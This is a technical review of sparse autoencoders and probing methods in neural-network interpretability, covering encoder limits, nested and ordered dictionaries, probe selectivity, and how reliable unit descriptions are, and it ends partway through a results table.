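### What a one-pass encoder can miss

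A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search for a code with a single calculation. It uses an ordinary one-layer encoder, with a function σ that leaves few units active:

z = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

Researchers usually train SAEs on the activations of a larger network, so x is a list of activations from one of that network's layers. The SAE's units are a second set, learned to describe the units in that layer.

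Adding an L1 penalty, λ(|z1| + … + |zn|), to the squared error can make the code sparse, with σ setting negative values to zero. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero activations. If an atom of length 1 has inner product a with the input and doesn't overlap with other active atoms, its best activation is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, inner products of 6 and 0.5 become activations of 5.5 and 0. The atoms must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the activations and lengthening the atoms.

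TopK selection keeps the k largest activations unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Every input then gets the same number of active units, even if some inputs are simpler. TopK also makes a unit harder to describe, since its activation can be set to zero merely because other units have become more active. Bussmann and colleagues use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, 40 per input on average. After training, it uses a fixed threshold instead of comparing activations with each other.

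A one-pass encoder can fail even when the best code is unique and easy to find. One example uses three equal-length atoms in a plane, 120° apart, so that d1 + d2 + d3 = 0. If activations must be nonnegative and at most two units can be active, each point in the plane has exactly one code. In the codes for d1, d1 + d2 and d1 + d3, unit 1 has an activation of 1.

Before selection, unit 1 computes w·x + b. The last two inputs add up to d1, because d2 + d3 = −d1. Adding their two requirements gives w·d1 + 2b = 2, while the first input gives w·d1 + b = 1. Hence b = 1 and w·d1 = 0. The input 2d1 then gets an activation of 1, but its correct activation is 2. The correct code is piecewise linear, with a different slope on each side of d1, while a single weighted sum has the same slope everywhere.

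O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-pass encoder must fall short of the best sparse codes when a linear map compresses codes with two or more active units into fewer dimensions. This shortfall, called the amortisation gap, exists even where a slower method is guaranteed in theory to recover every code. The theorem covers all possible sparse combinations, many of which may never occur in real data, and it does not give the size of the gap on such data.

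On synthetic data, typically with 16 true units compressed into 8 numbers, more expressive encoders inferred the codes substantially better for little extra computation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that a more expressive encoder closes the gap to the best code for each input only if it is also trained well enough to return that code. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes finding better algorithms that can handle tens of millions of units as an open problem.

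Replacing an SAE's encoder after training may not help much. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares SAEs with methods that solve the coding problem separately for each input, using synthetic data with 50 to 200 true units. The SAEs' performance levelled off far below that of these methods, even with enough measurements to guarantee exact recovery in theory. The paper attributes the gap to the encoder in one passage and to the dictionary's atoms in a figure caption. The second explanation is based on another experiment, in which an iterative solver using the SAE's frozen dictionary still did worse than a solver that had learned its own dictionary.

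The frozen-dictionary experiment is the more direct evidence, and it favours the caption's explanation. But both explanations could be true. An SAE learns its atoms together with its encoder, so a weak encoder could cause training to produce atoms that suit it, and a better encoder added later would still have to use those atoms.

### Matching pursuit as an encoder

Costa and colleagues build the iterative search into the network. Their Matching Pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) runs a fixed number of matching pursuit steps and trains the atoms through them. The encoder uses the decoder's atoms instead of its own weights, which roughly halves the number of parameters.

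On MNIST, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better than four one-pass SAEs at every sparsity level tested. With ten active units, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. In a dictionary of 1,000 atoms, those with the largest average activations looked like whole digits, and MP-SAE tended to select them first. The most frequently used atoms looked like pen strokes and were usually selected later. The other SAEs mostly used the same kind of atom throughout.

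MP-SAE's atoms overlapped more than those of the one-pass SAEs, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. Costa and colleagues measure overlap with the Babel function, which adds up an atom's absolute cosines with a group of other atoms and reports the worst case. The pattern fits the way the algorithm works, because subtracting an atom makes similar atoms less attractive at the next step. (One sentence in their appendix on vision models reverses the result, but the figure beside it agrees with the main text.)

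*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper, reports that MP-SAE reconstructs better at equal sparsity on four vision models. It also shows that running more steps after training can lower the error further, whereas TopK SAEs can get worse when k changes. MP-SAE's inductive bias may fit badly where the data have no hierarchy, and the paper presents the method as a research tool without claiming it is a superior SAE.

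Costa and colleagues restate a classical theorem that matching pursuit eventually reaches the best reconstruction the dictionary allows. This guarantee is a little weaker than it appears, because the theorem assumes that atoms are selected by the absolute value of the inner product, while their printed algorithm selects the largest signed value. On the input (6, 1, 0.5), the signed rule stalls after three steps with a squared residual of 0.81, because the only nonzero inner product left is negative. Yet the three atoms could reconstruct this input exactly, with positive activations of 3.94, 2.29 and 0.5.

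A code can be better in this sense without being easier to read. In the same example, the second atom has an inner product of 5.84 with the input, but matching pursuit gives its unit an activation of only 0.44. To predict that activation, a person would need to know which atoms the algorithm had already chosen, as well as what the unit's own atom looks like.

### Ranking the active units of each input

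Matching pursuit orders the units as a by-product of its search. *Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (Bertens, 2016) instead trains a one-pass autoencoder in which the size of the activations determines the order. The method sorts the units from most to least active for each input, so a unit can come first for one image and tenth for another. It then applies deterministic nested dropout to the sorted code.

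The objective multiplies the error remaining after the first n units by n, so later errors get more weight. For example, errors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2, while errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 give 1.1, although both sets sum to 0.8 without the weights. The loss is therefore lower when a few units can fully reconstruct an input, which encourages sparsity without an L1 penalty or a preset k.

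The training procedure only approximates this objective. It updates each unit using the error at that unit's own place in the list, leaving out the errors of the longer prefixes that include it. It also replaces the derivative of the activation function with a hand-designed rule.

Bertens tested a network with 169 hidden units on 7 × 7 colour patches from CIFAR-10. The network learned edge and colour filters, and the first few active units contributed most of the reconstruction. Bertens didn't compare it with another autoencoder, so the experiment doesn't show that sorting works better than an ordinary sparsity penalty. Bertens also states that the method can't learn redundant units, but doesn't measure how much the units overlap. Nearly identical units could still be active for different inputs.

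### Nested dictionaries

An order that changes with each input helps a person read that input, but it doesn't show which units to inspect first in the code as a whole. Matryoshka SAEs add a coarse global order to sparse selection. Bussmann and colleagues designed them to fix feature absorption.

Suppose that an ordinary punctuation mark has the representation (1, 0) and a comma has (1, 1), because a comma has the general property plus one of its own. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), a comma needs two active units, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. With a special unit-length atom along (1, 1), it needs only one, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Minimising the penalty therefore selects the special atom for commas and leaves the (1, 0) unit inactive on them. Someone who had labelled the (1, 0) unit "punctuation" after looking at typical examples would wrongly expect it to be active on every comma.

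A Matryoshka SAE divides its units into nested groups and adds up their reconstruction errors. For Gemma-2-2B, the groups contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 units. If the punctuation unit is in the first group and the comma unit is in a later one, the first group must reconstruct commas without the comma unit. Its squared error on a comma is 2 if the punctuation unit is inactive and 1 if it is active, so training now favors keeping the punctuation unit active on commas.

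Bussmann and colleagues tested this with units that track the first letter of a word. They used a classifier trained on the raw activations to locate the letter information, then counted how often the matching SAE units failed to fire and a unit for one specific word fired instead. With 40 active units on average, this absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one unit per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three.

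The drawbacks were modest, with explained variance falling from 72% to 70% and training taking about 50% longer with five groups. The trade seems worthwhile for inspection, since it removes a systematic kind of exception from the descriptions of general units while only slightly increasing the residual. However, first letters are an unusually clean test case because there is no ambiguity about which words start with a given letter.

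*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested SAEs on synthetic data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. The Matryoshka SAE separated children from parents, but as a side effect it pushed the atoms of siblings away from each other, which distorted their true relation. Ordinary SAEs preserved the similarity of siblings but merged children with parents. MP-SAE recovered both relations as long as the siblings' atoms didn't overlap too much.

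Within a group, Matryoshka units remain interchangeable. The nested losses don't guarantee that another training run will produce the same units, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

### Ordered SAEs

Wang and colleagues take the idea to its limit by treating every unit as its own group. Their Ordered SAE selects the top k units for an input and trains the resulting code with nested dropout. They aim to make every run produce the same units in the same order.

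The first test used synthetic data, with 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions and five active per sample. Some atoms were much more common than others, which gave the dictionary a true order. The table shows averages over ten seeds. Match is the average cosine similarity between paired atoms, and order agreement is the rank correlation with the true order.

| Method | Match to true atoms | Match between seeds | Order agreement | Reconstruction error |
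|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK SAE | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The increase from 0.48 to 0.81 is large, but it is hard to attribute to ordering alone given the last column. The plain SAE could represent the Ordered SAE's solution, which has a much lower error under the plain SAE's own objective, so the plain SAE must have stopped at a poor solution. Part of the gain may come from the training schedule, which freezes units one after another.

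Wang and colleagues were also surprised by the low error, and they ran a second synthetic test with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions. When the atoms were about equally common, the Ordered SAE, the TopK SAE and the Matryoshka SAEs all scored about 0.9 on matching the true atoms. The Ordered SAE still had the better order, with a correlation of about 0.5, but its reconstruction error was higher. The Ordered SAE thus reliably produces an order, but whether it finds the true atoms better than competing SAEs depends on how well those SAEs were trained.

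In the table, the plain SAE's runs with different seeds matched each other better than they matched the truth (0.57 against 0.48), so agreement between runs doesn't establish that the atoms are right.

Wang and colleagues trained nine seeds of each method on Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 units, 80 of them active at a time. The results were mixed. The order of units was most consistent across seeds in the Ordered SAEs, with a correlation of almost 0.8, and their early units were also more stable. Over the whole dictionary, however, both kinds of Matryoshka SAE were more stable. The Ordered SAEs also reconstructed the activations slightly worse, so the comparison used checkpoints with similar losses.

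A high order score can partly reflect units that never learned much. On a smaller model, Pythia-70M, two Ordered SAEs that started from the same seed but trained on different text agreed almost perfectly on order. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the units late in the order had barely changed from their starting values.

### A counterexample to the recovery theorem

Wang and colleagues also give a theorem for data that are exact sums of at most k atoms of length 1, with nonnegative activations. If the spark of the true dictionary exceeds 2k, any global minimum of the ordered objective recovers exactly the true atoms, ordered from most to least common. The encoder in the theorem can be any function, so the limits of a one-pass encoder don't apply.

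A case with two atoms shows that this is false. Let the atoms have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. Half the samples equal the first atom, half equal the second, and one unit may be active per sample. The atoms aren't parallel, so they are linearly independent and the spark condition holds. The two prefixes, unit 1 alone and both units together, have equal weight.

| Solution | Error with unit 1 only | Error with both units | Objective |
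|---|---|---|---|
| True atoms, each used for its own samples | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| First true atom, used for all samples | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Average direction, used for all samples | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The true solution reconstructs every sample when both units are available, but the first prefix loses half the samples completely. A single atom halfway between the two true atoms has a squared cosine of 0.9 with every sample, so it leaves an error of 0.1 in each prefix. This single-atom solution is the global minimum, so unit 1 matches neither true atom and unit 2 is never active.

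The problem remains when the frequencies are unequal. If 60% of the samples lie along the first atom, the true solution has an objective of 0.20 and the best single direction has about 0.096.

With equal frequencies, the true atoms are optimal only if the weight on the first prefix is less than 1 minus their cosine, here 0.2. An assumption linking the atoms' overlap to the prefix weights in this way would exclude the counterexample, but the theorem doesn't include one. Its spark condition excludes linearly dependent atoms but allows almost parallel ones.

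The mistake is in a lemma, according to which minimising the ordered objective also minimises the error of the full code. The proof in Appendix A is meant to show that if some error remains, the objective can be lowered. When the last unit is never active, the proof relies on removing that unit's atom to strictly lower the objective, but removing an unused atom changes nothing. This step fails in the counterexample, where the last unit is never active.

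If the last unit is active, the proof multiplies the residuals by that unit's activations and sums over the samples. According to the proof, this sum can't be zero because neither factor is zero. But positive and negative terms can cancel. When the error is at a minimum, they should cancel except for any component along the last atom, because otherwise rotating that atom slightly would reduce the error.

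The theorem's final step also has a gap. It infers from the spark condition that the dictionary is unique, but that condition guarantees only that the codes are unique once the dictionary is known.

Nested dropout had no such conflict for linear codes without a sparsity limit, because the best single direction is also part of the best pair. With sparse selection, a direction that represents many inputs moderately well can displace atoms that represent fewer inputs perfectly. Matryoshka groups reduce this problem because overlapping atoms in the same group don't compete for an earlier position, but atoms in different groups still do.

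The first synthetic test barely tests for this problem, because random atoms in 80 dimensions typically have cosines of only about 0.1. Ordering could explain the weaker reconstructions on Gemma-2-2B if it pulls units away from better atoms, but Wang and colleagues point out that limited tuning could also explain them. Better agreement among early units doesn't show that those units are correct. In the two-atom case, every run that reaches the minimum finds the same average direction first, so unit 1 is stable across seeds even though it is wrong.

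## Probing: selecting units by what they predict

An inspector often has a specific question about a network, such as which units respond to French text or to harmful requests. Scores based on reconstruction can't be used to answer it, because they don't depend on what the inspector is looking for. In probing, researchers use labelled examples to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from unit activations, and they select the units that are most useful for that prediction.

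### From labels to a ranking

The researcher first labels the inputs, say 1 for French text and 0 for other languages, and sets some aside for testing. The researcher then runs the network on the inputs without changing its weights and records the activations z1, …, zn. A linear probe computes the weighted sum w1z1 + … + wnzn + b. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit the probe, turns this sum into a probability and adjusts the probe's weights to make the training labels as likely as possible. Accuracy on the test examples shows whether the probe works on new inputs.

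A k-sparse probe may use at most k units. As with OLS, there are usually too many subsets to try, so people score each unit separately, keep the top k and refit the probe on those. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) list several scores, including the difference between a unit's mean activations in the two classes and the size of its weight in a probe with an L1 penalty. They also use a search that can find the optimal set when k is small. For speed, the search first discards units with small mean differences, so the chosen set is provably best only among the units that remain.

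The choice of score can change the ranking. Suppose unit A averages 10 in one class and 8 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10, while unit B averages 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ranking by the raw difference in means puts A first, although its two classes overlap almost completely. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives Cohen's d, which is 0.2 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks first.

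Ranking units by how well they predict labels can also reverse their ranking by reconstruction. In the four-input example, suppose the label is 1 when the second number of the original code is positive, as in (3, 1) but not (3, −1).

| Units used | Explained share of the data | Best accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Original unit 2 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Either mixed unit alone | 0.82 | 75% |
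| Both mixed units | 1.00 | 100% |

Keeping only the top unit of the original code would preserve 90% of the data's squared size but discard all information about the label. In the mixed code, a 1-sparse probe makes errors that a 2-sparse probe avoids by subtracting one unit from the other.

Units can be readable even when a feature is spread over several of them. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player". A network could represent this feature with three readable units, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer, but a 1-sparse probe for it would do badly.

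### Autoencoder units and language-model neurons

Fan's 2017 ranking of autoencoder units by class label is an early example. An ideal unit's activations fall in the lower half of its range for one class and in the upper half for the other. Each histogram bin has a penalty of −log₂(p), where p is the proportion of its inputs that belong to the class expected in that half, and the unit's score is the average penalty over all inputs. A unit that separates the classes perfectly scores 0, and one whose bins all contain the classes in equal proportions scores 1.

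On an MNIST autoencoder with 256 units, the best unit for separating each pair of digits scored 0.04 on 0 and 1, 0.09 on 2 and 7, 0.14 on 8 and 9, and 0.44 on the harder pair 4 and 9. The same units gave similar histograms on test images. Some units had therefore come to separate digits even though training did not use the labels.

Fan also tried a different ideal, in which the proportion of one class rises steadily from 5% in the lowest bin to 95% in the highest. This version ranked some nearly constant units second. A possible reason is that the cost becomes infinite when the top bin contains only the expected class, because the formula multiplies the 5% allowance for the other class by the logarithm of zero. (The paper lists negative scores for this version, which the formula can't produce.) The successful version also has a weakness, because it fixes the boundary at half the range. A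 unit that is always 0.25 for one class and 0.35 for the other would get an infinite cost, whereas logistic regression would put the boundary at 0.3.

Fan's best test used gene measurements from breast tissue. The unit that best separated tumours from normal samples in one group of patients also separated them almost perfectly in a group from another source. Fan shows this in histograms but gives no accuracy figure. Such a figure would need careful interpretation, because 96% of the second group's samples were tumours, so labelling every sample a tumour would be 96% accurate.

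Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probing to the neurons of seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 features, including programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. On the probing data set, many individual neurons seemed to detect a particular compound word almost perfectly. However, on a much larger sample of text, the same neurons were active for many unrelated phrases that the probing data set didn't contain.

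Three neurons that responded to "social security" also each responded to different, unrelated phrases. Only "social security" activated all three strongly, so the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from every other word combination observed. A sparse probe can therefore find a readable combination of units even when no single unit in it is readable alone.

Probing can also overstate a unit's precision when the feature is rare. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines precision, the proportion of detections that are correct, with recall, the proportion of actual cases detected. In raw text, though, titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest were section headings. A test set with too few non-titles can easily hide these false positives. If a unit is active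 on 95% of title words and 1% of other words, its precision is 99% when the classes are equally common but only 9% when one word in a thousand belongs to a title.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe with many weights may learn a task from its training examples even if the network has not represented the relevant feature. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this capacity. In their main experiment, they trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Run" might always be tagged as an adjective. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control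 task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can also learn arbitrary tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, a popular way to regularize probes, didn't reliably help.

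The control works only if each word keeps the same random tag every time it occurs. Barez and colleagues describe it as assigning random labels to inputs, which leaves out this requirement. If each occurrence got a fresh random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, so even a probe that had memorised the whole vocabulary would look selective.

Later work disputes what control tasks isolate. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its control tag never changes. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74% on the control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Activations can contain information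 about a random task because the tag depends only on the word, which activations usually identify. The paper traces the conflict between its experiments to the assumption that activations can't contain this information.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe. This measure was stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy was not. Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

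Choosing a 1-sparse probe's unit from a large code is a way of fitting the data, even though the probe has too few weights to memorise a vocabulary. If 65,536 units were each active at random on half of all inputs, about 128 of them would match the labels of ten examples perfectly, by being active on either exactly the positive examples or exactly the negative ones. These units would be right only half the time on new inputs, so a test on separate examples would show that they had matched by chance. Repeating the whole selection with shuffled labels would also show how good a match to expect by chance.

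### When the network doesn't use what a probe finds

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Ablation tests for this. Gurnee and colleagues used a probe to find neurons that were active almost only in French text, then set them to zero. In the smallest model, removing one such neuron raised the prediction loss on French by an average of 8% and barely affected other languages, so the model was using it. In the largest model, the loss on French rose by only 0.2%.

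In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) use gradients instead of ablation to study two systems that grade spoken English. They train a linear probe for a feature, and compare the direction its weights define in activation space with the direction that raises the predicted grade. Their measure is 1 when the two directions are at right angles, meaning the feature has no effect on the grade, and below 1 when more of the feature raises the grade.

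In the system that receives audio, a probe on the widest layer recovered the speaker's gender with 85% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), and the measure was 1.02. In the system that reads only transcripts, a probe on the last hidden layer identified native Dutch speakers with 66% accuracy, and the measure was 0.52. Being a native Dutch speaker was therefore harder to decode than gender but much more closely aligned with the grade. This isn't necessarily unfair, since human examiners had also given the Dutch speakers higher grades.

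The contrast calls for some caution because these accuracies were measured on the probes' own training data. The wide layer has 2,048 units and the training set had only 1,657 speakers, so an unrestricted linear probe could fit almost any labels. Labroo and colleagues restrained the probe with a penalty, but accuracy on new speakers would be more informative. Directions also tend to be closer to perpendicular in larger layers. The typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.02 with 2,048 units and 0.22 with the 20 units of the transcript system's last hidden layer. Comparisons within one layer are safer. In the wide layer, a probe for upper-intermediate proficiency was 82% accurate, about the same as the gender probe, and its measure was 0.93, as expected for a feature that should affect the grade.

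Probes recovered the features more easily from the codes of SAEs trained on these layers, but the measured effect of being Dutch nearly disappeared, with the measure moving from 0.52 to 0.92. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, and that objective does not ensure that it preserves the directions that matter most for the grade.

### SAE units against raw activations

If SAE units match real features, a probe that uses a few of them might need less data and be less easily misled than one that uses thousands of raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 data sets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran most of their experiments on the language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

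They ranked SAE units by the raw difference in mean activation and fitted a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128. The competing methods used the raw activations and were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each data set on validation examples and then measured it on test examples, because choosing by test results would have favoured whichever kind of probe had more attempts. They did this once with only the raw-activation methods available and once with the SAE probes added. The difference in AUC shows what a practitioner would gain from having an SAE. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

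With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
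| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | 8 data sets, with changes such as translation | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

For the last two rows, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation examples with wrong labels or unchanged inputs would have predicted test performance poorly.

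The translated inputs show that a unit can score well under a wrong description. One unit detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the unit wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The description "mentions of living rooms" fits the training data almost perfectly, but the unit responds to the English words.

Other units that predicted a label well had nothing to do with its meaning. A unit for punctuation distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts in that data set more often ended with a full stop. Inspecting the unit usefully exposed this flaw in the data, but Kantamneni and colleagues also found it by running an ordinary probe over other text and looking at where it responded most.

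A single SAE unit for ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in a grammar data set, and many of those labels were wrong according to a vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, the unit was more accurate than the larger SAE probe and the ordinary probe. This comparison favours classifiers that learned the given labels less closely, because one that reproduced them exactly would score zero. Across the whole data set, with the labels corrected, all the classifiers were about equally accurate.

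Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier report that SAE probes had a small advantage. That work used each unit's highest activation over the whole text, while their own probes had used only the last token (a word or part of a word). When they switched to the highest activation, SAE probes won on 19.6% of data sets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation probes could also use the whole text. The paper gives 60 as the number of data sets in this comparison, but the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If so, the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% would depend on just five data sets, though it still shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

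Newer SAE designs didn't predict labels significantly better than older ones. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* similarly found that, on synthetic data, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

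### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. Probes on SAE units did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed very well and took little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

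Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find readable units. He argued that relying on a few concepts might not help however good the units are, so even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes an advantage. He suggested that a fairer test would let a person read the units and decide which ones the classifier may use.

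Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that a small gap would not have worried him, but a large one suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept. He added that the team also based its decision on other failed applications and known defects of SAEs.

The results count against the hope that an SAE will already contain a unit, or a small group of units, for whatever feature an auditor cares about. But Marks is right that a unit can be readable even if it predicts less well than an ordinary probe. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the raw activations, while an SAE probe is limited to a reconstruction that has already lost information.

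Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small test similar to Marks's. They had a language model rank eight units by relevance, based on the units' descriptions, and then dropped the least relevant ones. On the changed inputs, this raised the AUC by 0.024 for one data set and 0.052 for another, much less than the AUC had fallen when the inputs were changed. For a third data set, they report a rise of 0.077 after pruning but conclude that the task needs all eight units, so the rise is probably a misprint for a fall.

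### Units that seemed to track reasoning

Several research teams have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing SAE activations on step-by-step reasoning with those on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They took reasoning text from worked mathematics problems and answers to general questions, and compared it with passages from a large collection of web text. For each unit, they recorded the highest activation in every passage, calculated Cohen's d between the two kinds of text, and kept the top 100 units.

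Besides more reasoning, worked solutions contain more mathematics and more phrases such as "let's break this down" than the ordinary passages do, so a unit that responds to either could rank highly. Ma and colleagues therefore found the tokens that activated each unit most strongly and inserted a few of them into the ordinary passages. A unit that tracks reasoning shouldn't activate much when "wait" or "therefore" is added to a passage that contains no reasoning.

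The test covered 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. The main results cover 14 of these, with 1,400 selected units. Insertion had a large effect (a Cohen's d of at least 0.8) on 614 units and a smaller but measurable effect on another 422. The remaining 364, or 26%, passed. The pass rate ranged from 10% to 55% across combinations.

Ma and colleagues set a low threshold for failing. They tried several ways of inserting tokens, classified each unit by the strongest effect, and counted it as weakly driven by tokens if that effect reached a d of 0.2. A unit that tracked reasoning but also responded slightly to "therefore" could fail, so the 614 large effects are more convincing.

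They then examined 248 of the units that had passed. A language model proposed a description of each unit and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the unit to more than half of its highest activation on the original reasoning passages. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the meaning but reduced the activation to less than 5% of that maximum. None of the units met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

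This is good evidence against naming a unit after the comparison that selected it. It is weaker evidence about how many units track reasoning, because the main experiments include no positive control. Running the same procedure on a unit with a well-established meaning would show how often an extensive search for counterexamples rejects an accurate description. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a network could spread reasoning over many units, in which case no test of single units would find it.

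They give a theoretical reason why SAEs might favour verbal cues over reasoning itself. Suppose that reasoning text always produces an activation of 1 along one direction, for a word such as "wait", and that the rest of the reasoning signal has the same total squared size but varies randomly over 100 other directions. Each of these has a typical activation of only 0.1. With λ = 0.6, the L1 penalty reduces every activation by 0.3 and sets those below 0.3 to zero. The cue keeps an activation of 0.7, while less than 0.3% of the squared size of the rest survives. The calculation assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is part of what the experiments were meant to test.

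## Whether selected units are easier to read and reproduce

Ma and colleagues could examine a few hundred units closely, but an SAE may have more than 100,000. To estimate how many are readable, researchers usually have a language model describe a sample of units and test whether the descriptions predict the units' activity.

### How description scoring works

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a typical procedure to score how well units can be described. It samples 200 random units from an SAE, excluding those that are almost never active. For each unit, the language model GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 passages on which the unit is most active and generates a short description, such as "math expressions". A separate copy of the model then receives the description and 100 passages. Half of them activate the unit at varying strengths, and the rest are random passages that don't.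 The model classifies each passage as activating the unit or not, and its accuracy is the unit's score, so guessing gives 0.5. People can also write and test descriptions, but not for thousands of units.

The predictions are only yes or no, so the score doesn't measure how well a description predicts the strength of a unit's activation. The describing model also gets only the strongest examples, and weaker activations may have a different cause. A description that leads to correct predictions for a unit's 30 strongest test passages and all 50 inactive ones, but for none of its 20 weakest active ones, still scores 0.80.

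Random inactive passages also make it hard to notice that a description is too broad. Suppose a unit is active only on the word "Monday" and its description is "days of the week". All 50 active passages mention Monday, so the predictions for them are correct. If two of the random passages mention another day, the score is still 0.98, even though the unit is inactive on six of the seven days. Catching this error requires passages that fit the description but don't activate the unit, such as the French translations that exposed the "living room" unit.

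The procedure also ignores what a unit contributes to the reconstruction. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the atoms of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so each unit kept its activity but received another unit's atom. The average description score stayed at 0.790. This is reasonable for a measure of when units are active, but a good description therefore doesn't tell an inspector what changing the unit would do.

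Chanin also gave the SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold to keep the usual number of units active. The average score was 0.694, so the baseline for this SAE is about 0.7 rather than 0.5.

### Neurons, random SAEs and random language models

SAEs became popular partly because single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. *Sanity Checks* credits *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and another early study with finding readable units in small models, including units for DNA sequences and legal terms. These examples don't show how often a raw neuron or a PCA direction would be as readable. The more recent studies of SAE reliability don't show this either, because they compare SAEs with other SAEs or deliberately restricted ones.

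The evidence is most limited for ordinary autoencoders. The studies of ordered units described earlier used correlations and latent traversals rather than description scores, so their results can't be compared with those for SAEs. It is plausible that SAE units are easier to read than an ordinary autoencoder's units, but this is mostly an inference from the mixing problem.

*Sanity Checks* does compare SAEs directly with partly random ones. One version fixes the decoder's atoms at random directions, another fixes the encoder's weights, and a third trains the atoms but keeps each at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 units on Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active per input. The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some unit activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the language model then places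 Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

| SAE version | Explained variance | One-unit probe accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
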